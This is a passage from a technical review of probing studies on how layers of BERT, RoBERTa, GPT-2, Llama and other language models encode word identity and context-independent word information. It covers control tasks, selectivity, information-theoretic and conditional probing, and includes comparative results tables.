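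### Removing the word from ModernBERT's last layer

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, tested what the last layer depends on by taking information away. They took pairs of nouns from different sentences, such as "gym" and "building", and trained a probe to name the relation between them. The probe gives each relation r the score

score(r) = e_wᵀ W_r e_v

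where e_w and e_v are the two nouns' vectors and W_r is a matrix that the probe learns. The test words never appeared in the probe's training data. As a control, Cao and colleagues subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors.

To remove the word, they replaced it with the mask token and kept the rest of the sentence. To remove the context, they changed the attention weights so that each token attended either only to itself or equally to every token. The table shows the average change in the controlled F1 score after each removal, for ModernBERT-large and for the left-to-right model Llama 3.1 8B.

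| Relation of the second noun to the first | ModernBERT, full score | Without word | Without context | Llama, full score | Without word | Without context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader term | 0.23 | −0.11 | −0.15 | 0.25 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| Narrower term | 0.20 | −0.07 | −0.14 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −0.04 |
| Whole | 0.17 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.27 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Part | 0.15 | −0.03 | −0.12 | 0.21 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
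| Synonym | 0.12 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.10 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Opposite | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0.15 | −0.07 | −0.06 |

In ModernBERT, losing the context hurt more than losing the word for all six relations, whereas in Llama, losing the word hurt more. The ModernBERT result may mean that its last layer keeps little information about the original word, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, ModernBERT is trained to guess masked words, so its last-layer vector for a masked noun already contains a guess at the noun, and a good guess makes removing the word look harmless. Second, forcing a model's attention weights puts it in a state that did not occur in training, which may damage its handling of the word as well as the context.

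Llama's results need similar care because of how Cao and colleagues removed the word. They used the vector of the token before it, which has no access to later tokens in a left-to-right model, so the probe had less context than it did with ModernBERT's masked vector. The larger drop in Llama is therefore compatible with Voita and colleagues' finding that next-word models lose information about the current token.

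In one test of ModernBERT, the word mattered more than its context for broader terms. Cao and colleagues trained probes only on direct pairs, such as "robin" and "bird", then tested them on indirect pairs, such as "robin" and "animal". For broader terms, removing the word lowered the score by 0.10, while removing the context lowered it by 0.06. They suggest that words far apart in the hierarchy appear in such different contexts that the context helps little. For narrower terms, the context still mattered slightly more.

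### Lost, diluted or harder to read

BERT retains much of the original word even in its last layer. A linear map recovers 93% of tokens from that layer, and the representations of one word used in two different senses are still more similar than those of two synonyms. More of the original word is lost in left-to-right models, whose top layers have to represent the next word. BERT may still lose some of this information, because the linear classifiers in *Model Internal Sleuthing* became worse at identifying a word's dictionary form with depth, and the decline was steepest in BERT and its relatives.

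The original word is best described as diluted in deeper layers. Its direct share of the vector falls to 4.5% and its total influence to 10.7%, and the rest comes from context. Another experiment by Brunner and colleagues supports this. They trained a map to recover the original tokens from one layer and tested it on the others. The map trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12. The map trained on layer 12 recovered 94% at layer 12 and did better on almost every layer below.

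A map trained on layer 12 also succeeds on layer 3, which suggests that the word stays in roughly the same directions while context builds up in others. If the upper layers had moved the word's information into new directions, the map should have failed. Training on layer 12 taught the map to ignore the directions that hold context, which training on layer 1 did not require. Brunner and colleagues instead interpret the result as a sign that the nature of token identity changes with depth. The two interpretations are partly compatible, since the map from layer 11 also did much worse on layer 12.

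Information about the original word is harder to extract from deeper layers because context dilutes it. Context can dominate raw cosine similarity, as a rogue coordinate can, but a linear map can still recover that information by ignoring the other directions. Standardisation recovers part of it without any training.

Because layer 12 still encodes the original word, the word's context-independent information is available there in principle, since anyone who can identify the token can look up its row in the embedding table. But a probe trained on layer 12 can also learn which words go with which answers, as Vulić and colleagues' probe apparently did with random vectors, even when the researcher wants to know what the layer has added.

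## What a probe shows when the word alone predicts the answer

The word "coast" is nearly always a noun, so a person can guess its part of speech without seeing the sentence. If a vector reveals which word it stands for, a part-of-speech probe can likewise answer with that word's usual tag and ignore the sentence. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, found that 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0.

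A probe's score mixes what a layer encodes about the word in general with what it encodes about the word's use in a particular context. The mixture changes with depth, so two layers can have the same score for different reasons. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers proposed several controls to separate the two kinds of information, and some of these changed the ranking of the layers.

### The order of tasks in BERT

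Tenney and colleagues wanted to find out where in BERT each kind of linguistic information appears. They kept BERT's weights fixed and trained a classifier for each of eight tasks, including parts of speech, phrases, grammatical relations between words, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Each classifier predicts a label from BERT's vectors for one or two stretches of text. This design, called edge probing, withholds the vectors of all other words, so any information the classifier uses about the rest of the sentence must come through the vectors it receives.

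They summarised the results for each task in two ways. For the centre of gravity, the classifier reads a weighted sum of all the layers,

h = γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L)

where h_ℓ is the token's vector at layer ℓ, γ is a scaling factor, and the weights s are positive and add up to 1. Training sets the weights along with the classifier, and the centre of gravity is the average layer number under them, Σ ℓ s_ℓ. For the expected layer, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of classifiers, each with access to one more layer than the one before, and recorded the gain from each added layer:

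Δ_ℓ = score(layers 0 to ℓ) − score(layers 0 to ℓ − 1)

expected layer = Σ ℓΔ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ, with both sums starting at layer 1

In BERT-large, part of speech came earliest in the layers, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Older language-processing software ran these steps in much the same order. BERT-base showed the same general pattern. Information about syntax was concentrated in a few layers, while some of the semantic tasks drew on nearly all of them. The order was an average, and individual sentences could depart from it. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers first labelled Toronto as a place. They changed the label to an organisation, the team, only after identifying Toronto as the one being beaten.

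Both sums start at layer 1, so the expected layer leaves out everything the classifier gets right from layer 0. Suppose a task's score is 0.89 at layer 0, 0.95 with layer 1 added, 0.97 with layer 2 added, and flat after that. The expected layer is (1 × 0.06 + 2 × 0.02) / 0.08 = 1.25, and it would be the same if the score at layer 0 had been 0.40 and the gains unchanged. The expected layer shows where context improves the score, so a low value for part of speech is no evidence that layers 1 and 2 are the best source of context-independent information.

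### Objections to the order

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the claimed order of tasks statistically. The order correlated very strongly with the expected layer (r = 0.933) but only weakly with the centre of gravity (r = 0.319, p = 0.44). It also correlated strongly (r = −0.869) with how unevenly a task's gains were distributed over the layers. The later tasks may therefore be those whose gains are more spread out, rather than those BERT solves at a greater depth.

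The expected layer can be high even when layer 1 helps a task most. For example, two tasks in a 24-layer model might both gain 0.05 from layer 1. If one gains nothing more, its expected layer is 1. If the other gains a further 0.005 from each of layers 2 to 24, its expected layer is 9.4, although layer 1 helps it ten times as much as any other layer. Niu and colleagues point out that, in the results for BERT-large, the largest gain came within the first four layers for every task and in layer 1 for six of the eight. They also object to averaging layer numbers, because the numbers show the order of the layers but not the distance between them.

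Niu and colleagues then built their own probe, GridLoc, which learns separate weights for each sentence, layer and token position. They ran it on BERT-base with 20 random seeds, using ten tasks that others had classed as surface, syntactic or semantic. The rank correlation between a task's best layer and its place in the order from surface to semantic was 0.503. Without the two surface tasks, sentence length and word content, it fell to 0.134. The layer with the most weight also varied between sentences and between seeds. They conclude that surface information is found in lower layers, but that the evidence doesn't separate syntax from semantics by layer.

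Later work supports parts of the original claim. *Derivational Probing* (2025) reports that, in BERT, small structures such as subject noun phrases emerge in the lower layers, and higher layers gradually combine them into the structure around the main verb. In *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, Aoyama and Schneider (2022) masked each of 55,590 tokens from English web reviews in turn, so that the word's identity could not reveal the answer. They then applied BERT-base's own prediction step to the vector at every layer. The expected layer was 3.68 for predicting a word with the right part of speech and 5.22 for predicting the right word.

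This result is better evidence that context settles a word's grammar before its identity, because it doesn't depend on a trained classifier, which could have learned the task itself. However, it does depend on the same averaging formula, and BERT trains only its last layer to make these predictions, as Aoyama and Schneider acknowledge. The overall figure also covers a wide range of expected layers, from 1.80 for the part of speech of particles, such as "not", to 6.68 for that of proper nouns.

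### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could achieve by memorising words. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "coast" might be a preposition in every sentence. They drew the tags with the same frequencies as the real ones. A probe can succeed on this task only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

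selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, an older LSTM model. On the first layer above its word vectors, a linear probe scored 97.2% on part of speech and 71.2% on the control, a gap (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A neural probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points on part of speech may come from its greater capacity to memorise. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

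Ranking ELMo's two layers by selectivity instead of accuracy reversed their order. The table gives the linear probe's results, with the control scores calculated from the other two columns. The untrained model has random weights on top of ELMo's own word vectors.

| Representation | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
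| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe predicts part of speech more accurately from layer 1 than from layer 2, where it barely beats a probe on an untrained model. Selectivity, however, is highest at layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe exploits word identity, which is easier to read from layer 1. To score nearly as well on layer 2, the probe would have to rely more on the part-of-speech information the model has computed.

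Selectivity doesn't measure context-independent information, and tends to be lower when a layer holds more of it. For example, "coast" is usually a noun, and a probe can use that fact without any information from the sentence. The control score is more useful for measuring context-independent information because it shows how easily a probe can recognise the word at a given layer.

Other researchers have criticised the control task itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, note that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table of the training words. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.48% on a control task for part of speech, only 19.80 points below its score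 on the real task. Judged by selectivity, it would be the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a good control score can come only from the probe and not from the representation.

### Why processing cannot add information

Pimentel and colleagues replaced accuracy with information, measured in bits. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about a word's tag T before one knows anything about the word. Eight equally likely tags give 3 bits. If R is BERT's vector for the word, the information that R carries about the tag is the drop in uncertainty:

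I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

They compare this with the information in a context-free baseline. A control function c takes BERT's vector, works out which word it belongs to and returns a fixed vector for that word, for example from fastText. The gain is the extra information in the contextual vector:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

In theory the gain can never be negative, because c(R) depends only on R, and processing R cannot add information about the tags. This rule, the data-processing inequality, also applies to BERT. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S and nothing else that varies, so I(T; BERT(S)) cannot exceed I(T; S). Two different sentences almost never get exactly the same vectors, so in principle the sentence can be recovered from its vectors, and I(T; S) cannot exceed I(T; BERT(S)) either. The two quantities must therefore be equal, so however much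 BERT learned in training, its vectors contain exactly as much information about the tags as the plain text does.

The argument also rules out ranking the layers by how much information they hold about a word. A word's vector at layer 0 identifies the word and its position. In principle, its vector at layer 5 or 12 identifies the whole sentence, including the word, so a perfect probe would never do better on an early layer than on a later one. When a real probe does, the early layer holds the information in a form that is easier to extract.

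Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 neural probes for each measurement and keeping the best. Their second baseline was a vector that initially identifies only the word, so all its information about tags comes from the labelled training text. The table shows how many bits of uncertainty remain with each representation.

| Task | Entropy | Word identity | fastText | BERT | Gain over fastText |
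|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Grammatical relation, English | 4.48 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

For part of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Where BERT's gain over fastText was negative, the cause is estimation error from the probes' limited training data. In English, fastText reduces the entropy of part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.39 without any context, so a part-of-speech probe can show very little of what the rest of the sentence adds. Context can add more when the task is to predict the grammatical relation between two words, and on that task BERT beat fastText in all eleven languages, by up to 12% of the entropy.

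Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but nothing about BERT, and that researchers should instead define and measure ease of extraction. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes one measure, the length of the shortest message that transmits both the labels and the probe that predicts them. The message is shorter when the labels are easier to extract from a layer.

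### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give another definition. They use the theory of usable information, which limits the reader to a fixed family of probes V, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains is that of the best probe in the family:

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log f(y | R) over all probes f in V

Unlike Shannon information, usable information can increase with processing. An encrypted document and its plain text contain the same information about the document's topic, but a linear classifier can use only the plain text. Similarly, BERT's layers can make hard-to-extract information usable by a simple probe.

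Hewitt and colleagues also changed the comparison with the baseline. The usual method trains one probe on the baseline B and another on the deep layer R, then subtracts the scores. They instead train one probe on B alone and another on B and R joined end to end:

simple gain = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R)

conditional gain = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B and R)

For example, suppose a property has 3.0 bits of entropy. The baseline, layer 0, leaves 0.5 bits unexplained, a deep layer also leaves 0.5, and the two together leave 0.1.

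simple gain = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

conditional gain = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

The simple comparison suggests that the deep layer contributes nothing new. In fact it supplies 0.4 of the 0.5 bits that the baseline lacks. It scores no better on its own because it has also lost something, and running the comparison the other way shows how much. Adding layer 0 to the deep layer also lowers the uncertainty from 0.5 to 0.1, so 0.4 bits that a probe can extract from layer 0 are no longer easy to extract from the deep layer. The remaining 2.1 of the 2.9 explained bits are available from either. (This split assumes that the probe learns nothing from the combination that neither layer would provide separately.)

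The example works only with a limited family of probes. A perfect probe could identify the word from the deep layer alone, so adding layer 0 would leave the same 0.5 bits. Pimentel and colleagues proved that the simple and conditional gains are equal for perfect probes.

Hewitt and colleagues applied both comparisons to RoBERTa-base with linear probes. The simple gain for part of speech declined in the later layers. The conditional gain, which counts only information that layer 0 lacks, persisted much deeper into the network, so only the information already available at layer 0 declined. Conditioning also narrowed the differences between layers for grammatical relations, but it changed nothing for named entities or sentiment. In ELMo, the first contextual layer led the second on coarse part-of-speech tags by 0.04 bits without conditioning (0.20 against 0.16) and by 0.02 bits with it (0.22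 against 0.20).

### Gains from one layer to the next

Both comparisons use layer 0 as the baseline for every layer. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue that this shows where most information is available, not where the model first produces it. They compared each layer with the one directly below it, and they also computed a conditional version:

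conditional local gain at layer i = accuracy(layers i and i − 1 together) − accuracy(layer i − 1)

The study trained small neural probes on separate BERT-base models for seven languages. It scored part-of-speech tagging separately for words with their most frequent tag and for words with another tag, such as "love" used as a noun if it is more often a verb. The table shows the layer at which each measure peaked, averaged over the seven models.

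| Measure | Most frequent tag | Other tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over layer 0 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| Conditional gain over layer 0 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| Gain over the previous layer | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Conditional gain over the previous layer | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Conditioning on layer 0 moved the peak deeper, as in RoBERTa. In four of the seven models, the conditional gain peaked earlier for unusual tags than for usual ones, although one would expect the unusual tags to cause the deeper peak because the word alone cannot predict them. The local gains were largest at the bottom of the network, and the first three layers contributed about 76% of the total gain for both kinds of tag. Most of what context adds about part of speech therefore appears almost as soon as attention has mixed in some of the sentence, which agrees with the early gains in the semantic-class probes of Zhao and colleagues.

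Kunz and Kuhlmann warn that the pattern is not stable. Layer 1's share of the gain for usual tags ranged from 0% in the German and Turkish models to 44% in the Finnish one. The measure also ignores losses, and BERT's layers can pass information upwards unchanged, so a gain at one layer does not necessarily mean that the layer below lacked the information. The exact peak of a curve can also mean little. Niu and colleagues cite a probe for verb tense whose scores at layers 6 and 11 of BERT-base differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

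### Controls in studies from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use selectivity. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) probed seven masked language models on six African languages. Selectivity for part of speech was generally low in the early layers, rose through the middle, levelled off in the deeper layers and fell slightly at the end. It was not always positive for Igbo, which few of the models were trained on much. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* also reports control scores well below the real scores for BERT-base on five tasks.

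*Model Internal Sleuthing* gives enough detail to show where such a rise comes from. Its controls assign each word form a random label. The table gives results for its linear probes on BERT-base, which predict a word's inflection (such as plural or past tense) or its dictionary form. The control scores are calculated from the published accuracy and selectivity.

| Depth in the network | Inflection | Control | Selectivity | Dictionary form | Control | Selectivity |
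|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.934 | 0.586 | 0.348 | 0.858 | 0.764 | 0.094 |
| 25% | 0.971 | 0.485 | 0.486 | 0.773 | 0.641 | 0.132 |
| 50% | 0.977 | 0.421 | 0.556 | 0.665 | 0.531 | 0.134 |
| 75% | 0.966 | 0.370 | 0.596 | 0.564 | 0.450 | 0.114 |
| 100% | 0.951 | 0.342 | 0.609 | 0.507 | 0.406 | 0.101 |

Selectivity for inflection rises by 0.261 from the bottom layer to the top, but accuracy rises by only 0.017. Nearly all of the increase comes from the control probe, which gets worse as words become harder to identify. So higher selectivity in the upper layers doesn't mean they contain more information about inflection. The rise that Aduah and Meyer found may have a similar cause. For the dictionary form, selectivity stays near 0.1 at every depth, because predicting "walk" from "walked" is mostly a matter of recognising the word, which is what the control subtracts.

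Recent work also pays more attention to choosing the right control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies large left-to-right models and assigns random labels to positions instead of words, since position is the shortcut its probes could exploit. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) builds on conditional probing but chooses the baseline according to the research question, and adds a ceiling, the score that the full input could support. The ceiling matters for part of speech. If layer 0 already gets 89% of tags right and the best possible score is 98%, a rise to 95% is two-thirds of the possible improvement. Other studies still train a separate probe on static vectors. For example, *'Layer su Layer'* (2026) uses fastText as the baseline for four BERT-like models on an Italian construction. That design has the weakness shown in the worked example,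 since a layer that gains contextual information can still look no better than the baseline if it has lost some information about the word.

### Early layers and the word's usual tag

The controls support part of the claim that early layers carry more context-independent information, because a simple probe identifies words most easily near the bottom of the network. Control scores fell with depth in ELMo and BERT. In RoBERTa, the part-of-speech information already available at layer 0 became harder to extract in later layers. Later layers may still contain the information, since the linear map of Brunner and colleagues recovered most tokens from BERT's last layer.

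The comparison itself made deeper layers appear to encode less about part of speech overall. Scores fell because the word's usual tag became harder to extract, which hid the contextual information those layers retained. The early peaks reported by Tenney and colleagues and by Kunz and Kuhlmann don't support the claim about context-independent information either. Their measures leave out layer 0 or subtract the layer below, so they mostly capture what context adds, perhaps plus some benefit from joining the pieces of split words.

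None of these studies tests context-independent information directly, because their labels describe a word in a particular sentence. A direct test could train a probe to predict a word's most frequent tag, whatever its tag in the current sentence, and score it only on words absent from the training data. Memorising each word's tag would then not help, and a layer would score well only if it placed new words near known words of the same kind.

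## Whether the pattern found in BERT holds for other models

Most of the evidence that layers 1 to 5 match human ratings best comes from BERT. RoBERTa has the same architecture and nearly the same training task, yet its embedding layer scores highest. If small changes in training can cause this difference, the advantage of the first few layers may be specific to BERT and not hold for masked language models in general.

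### Nine models on the same word pairs

Bommasani and colleagues ran their comparison with human ratings on nine sets of weights from 2018 and 2019. Besides BERT and RoBERTa, these include GPT-2, XLNet and DistilBERT. XLNet predicts words in a shuffled order, so it can use words from both sides, and DistilBERT is a six-layer model trained to imitate BERT-base. The table shows each model's best score using 100,000 sentences in total, or about 50 per word, with the best layer in brackets.

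| Model (number of layers) | RG65 | WS353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (12) | 0.698 (1) | 0.702 (1) | 0.501 (3) | 0.349 (3) |
| BERT-large (24) | 0.775 (2) | 0.718 (6) | 0.504 (1) | 0.369 (9) |
| DistilBERT (6) | 0.725 (1) | 0.716 (1) | 0.508 (0) | 0.321 (1) |
| RoBERTa-base (12) | 0.660 (0) | 0.692 (0) | 0.510 (0) | 0.421 (0) |
| RoBERTa-large (24) | 0.709 (7) | 0.656 (6) | 0.496 (0) | 0.380 (0) |
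| XLNet-base (12) | 0.624 (1) | 0.663 (0) | 0.519 (1) | 0.404 (3) |
| XLNet-large (24) | 0.652 (3) | 0.702 (3) | 0.550 (6) | 0.455 (3) |
| GPT-2 small (12) | 0.516 (1) | 0.640 (0) | 0.455 (2) | 0.313 (6) |
| GPT-2 medium (24) | 0.533 (1) | 0.683 (0) | 0.451 (3) | 0.306 (0) |
| word2vec | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.442 | 0.364 |

Low layers work best in every model. In 30 of the 36 results the best layer is between 0 and 3, and no model's best layer is above its halfway point. The models differ on whether any later layer beats layer 0, the embedding layer. Layer 0 is best in 11 results, six of which come from the two RoBERTa models.

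Layer 0 scores best in RoBERTa-base on all four test sets, which is harder to attribute to luck than any single win. RG65, for example, has only 65 word pairs, so its scores have a standard error of about 0.07. On SimVerb-3500, the largest set, RoBERTa-base scores 0.421 at layer 0, while no layer of BERT-base exceeded 0.395, even with a million sentences. RoBERTa's embedding layer therefore does well on verbs, and doesn't win only because the layers above it do badly.

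### What could move the best layer

Bommasani and colleagues note that models with nearly identical architectures can end up with quite different knowledge of words, but they did not test why.

The best-supported explanation is the use of raw cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the distortion from rogue dimensions grew far more between layers 0 and 1 in RoBERTa than in BERT. This could hide a real improvement at RoBERTa's layer 1, so some of layer 0's lead in RoBERTa probably comes from the uncorrected cosines.

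The number of sentences averaged may also matter. Averaging over 50 sentences leaves some noise in every layer except the embedding layer, where only the position varies. With more sentences, BERT-large's best layer on SimLex-999 was much higher in the network, and Bommasani and colleagues report the same tendency in the other models they tested. RoBERTa's best layer might also be higher with a million sentences.

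The tokeniser is a weaker candidate. RoBERTa has about 50,000 tokens to BERT's 30,000, so it splits fewer words and has less to gain from recombining the pieces. But GPT-2 small uses the same tokeniser as RoBERTa and peaks at layers 1, 0, 2 and 6. BERT also splits almost none of the words in SimLex-999, yet it still peaks at layer 3 on that dataset.

This type of tokeniser complicates comparisons because, as the *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* points out, it can encode a word differently at the start of a text and in the middle of one. In RoBERTa and GPT-2, "coast" with a space before it is a different token from "coast" without one. A researcher who feeds in the bare word may therefore look up an embedding that the model rarely uses in running text.

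The remaining possible explanation is the training recipe. RoBERTa dropped BERT's second training task and trained for longer on about ten times as much text. Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time and measured the effect on word meaning by layer. The closest evidence is from *Model Internal Sleuthing*, which probed two left-to-right models, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, at several points in training. The probes' accuracy at predicting a word's dictionary form was highest early on and tended to fall as training continued. If masked models behave the same way, longer training would make RoBERTa's upper layers a weaker source of word identity. However, RoBERTa-large had the same recipe and peaks at layers 6 and 7 on two of the four sets, so the recipe can't be the whole explanation.

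### Predicting 58 word ratings from ten models

Ratings of word pairs test only similarity. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) used 58 properties of single words, including frequency, concreteness, emotional tone, the age at which people learn the word and how fast they recognise it. All of these properties describe a word in general rather than one use of it. The ten models were BERT-large, RoBERTa-large, DeBERTa-v3-large, two encoders built for comparing texts, and five left-to-right models, including Qwen3-32B.

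For each layer, they trained a linear regression on some words and scored it on others, so memorising words could not raise the score. They built each word's vector in three ways: from the word alone, from the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and by averaging over 50 sentences. Using context raised the median score by 0.112 compared with the word alone, and the score rose for all 58 properties.

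Context also made scores more similar across layers. They stayed at 80% to 90% of the maximum through much of the network, whereas scores for the word alone rose to sharper and later peaks. RoBERTa-large was especially flat, while Qwen3-32B peaked sharply in the middle layers. A table of best layers, like the one above, exaggerates the differences between models because a tiny lead can decide which of several nearly equal layers counts as best.

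The final layer was never the best for any property in any model, but this result depends on how the layers are scored. Tikhomirova and Wulff ranked them by selectivity, which is the R² on the real ratings minus the R² on ratings shuffled among the words. Guessing the average every time gives an R² of 0. On shuffled ratings, R² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, because a regression that has fitted noise predicts new words worse than the average does. Selectivity is therefore inflated most for layers where the regression does worst on shuffled ratings. For example, a hypothetical layer with an R² of 0.50 on real ratings and −0.30 on shuffled ones has a selectivity of 0.80. It would rank above a layer with 0.55 and −0.05, whose selectivity is 0.60, although the second layer predicts the ratings better.

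In the encoders, the top fifth of layers contained 7% of the best layers by selectivity but 30% by plain R². Plain R² seems the better guide here, since the test words were new to the regression anyway. In the left-to-right models, the top fifth contained under 1% of the best layers on either score.

The properties also peaked at different depths, in a similar order in all ten models. Frequency peaked early, and concreteness and emotional tone peaked later. So even for context-independent information, the best layer depends on the property. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the breadth of the peaks varied more from model to model than between encoders and left-to-right models. They add that their design can't separate the effects of architecture from those of training.

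### Restoring a word and predicting the next one

Masked and left-to-right models are likely to differ in their top layers. Take "river" in "The kitten sat on the river bank." When BERT restores the word at that position, its final vector has to score "river" highly. GPT-2's final vector at the same position has to score the next word, "bank", highly, so "river" matters only as a clue to what follows. A left-to-right model also has access only to the preceding words, so in "the bank of the river" it has to represent "bank" before it processes "river".

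In *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of model on Word-in-Context, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. They computed the cosine between the word's two vectors at each layer and answered "same" if it passed a threshold. They also repeated each sentence and took the word's vector from the second copy, to give the 32-layer Llama 2 both sides of the context.

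| Model and input | Best layer, raw | Accuracy (%) | Best layer, standardised | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 23 | 67.8 | 22 | 71.0 |
| Llama 2, one copy | 6 | 60.9 | 11 | 63.6 |
| Llama 2, repeated | 9 | 64.5 | 8 | 68.1 |

Llama 2 does best about a third of the way up or lower, while BERT-large does best near the top. When Liu and colleagues instead used the vector of the token just before the repeated word, from which the model predicts that word, accuracy rose steadily with depth. This fits the idea that Llama 2's upper layers shift from representing the current word to predicting the next one.

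These results are about meaning in context, so they don't show that context-independent information sits in Llama 2's lower layers. The best layers for the two kinds of information can be far apart. In BERT-large, the best layer is 22 on Word-in-Context but never above 15 on the ratings of words out of context, even with a million sentences.

Two other studies of left-to-right models also suggest that meaning is strongest below the top layers. Ait Hou and Hwa measured a lexical contribution ratio in the 40-layer Llama-2-13B. A higher ratio means that the word counts for more relative to its meaning. The ratio fell from 0.911 at layer 1 to 0.262 at layer 11, then rose to 0.476 by layer 21. That low point is near Llama 2's best layer on Word-in-Context, although the two studies used models of different sizes. The *Technical Manual* describes a 2026 study of three left-to-right models in which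 the two senses of an ambiguous word were most distinct in the middle layers and became less distinct near the top.

RoBERTa shows a different pattern. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) took the top word guesses from each layer and counted how many were real words. RoBERTa's share of real words started high, fell in layers 6 to 8, where the guesses became rare character strings and punctuation, and then recovered. GPT-2 and Pythia followed other patterns. RoBERTa's fall and recovery resemble the results for the masked model of Voita and colleagues, which lost information about the token and regained it in its top layers. But RoBERTa was trained to predict words only from its top layer, so nonsense guesses from layer 7 don't prove that the layer has lost the word.

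In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, the encoders lost a word's dictionary form fastest, and the largest left-to-right models kept it best. This goes against the idea that masked models keep the current word, because if they did, classifiers should find it easily in their upper layers. Vector size may explain the result, since a linear classifier can separate thousands of words more easily when the vectors are longer. Llama 3.1 8B's vectors have 4,096 numbers, while BERT-base's have 768.

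### How far the training objective explains the differences

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, argue that the training objective shapes how representations change with depth. They measured how widely a text's token vectors spread at each layer. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between the vectors, and pᵢ is each eigenvalue's share of their total, then

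entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy is 0 if all the vectors point the same way, and log k if they spread evenly over k directions. In Pythia-410M it dropped sharply in the middle layers. In BERT-base it stayed high throughout. Skean and colleagues attribute this to BERT processing all the tokens at once, which makes it less necessary to discard any.

Skean and colleagues also compared image models. The one that predicts the next patch of an image had the same dip in its middle layers, and those layers worked best. Four others, including two that restore hidden patches, improved up to the last layer. Skean and colleagues conclude that predicting the next item causes the dip in both text and image models.

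The training objective explains less about which layer is best. On 32 tasks that compare or classify whole texts, some middle layer beat the last one in nearly every case, by 2 to 16 percentage points. BERT is trained to restore hidden items, as those two image models are, yet its last layer was not its best. These tasks score whole texts, so they don't show which layer holds the most information about single words.

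The training objective does not predict the best layer for words out of context either. BERT-base and GPT-2 small mostly peak at layers 0 to 3 despite having different objectives. The results for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base differ at layer 0, even though both models have the same objective. The objective seems to matter most in the upper half of a network, where the model prepares its prediction.

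GPT-2 has a different training objective from BERT, but its lower layers also seem to hold context-independent information. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, Hatua (2025) swapped the activations of a positive word, such as "wonderful", for those of a negative one, one layer at a time, and measured how far a sentiment classifier's output moved. The effect of a swap hardly varied between sentences in the first four layers (0.038 on average), but varied about nine times as much in the other eight (0.356). Hatua concludes that GPT-2's early layers detect a word's sentiment independently of context.

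The method partly explains this result. In the lower layers, the vector at the word's position still mostly represents that word, so swapping it is almost the same as changing the word in the text. In higher layers, attention has already copied the sentiment to other positions, so a swap at the original position has less predictable effects. Hatua's experiment therefore shows through how many layers the word's sentiment stays at its original position, which is close to but not the same as where GPT-2 stores it. Changes of context such as negation and sarcasm mostly had their largest effect in the last layer, but the classifier reads that layer directly.

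### Encoders released since 2024

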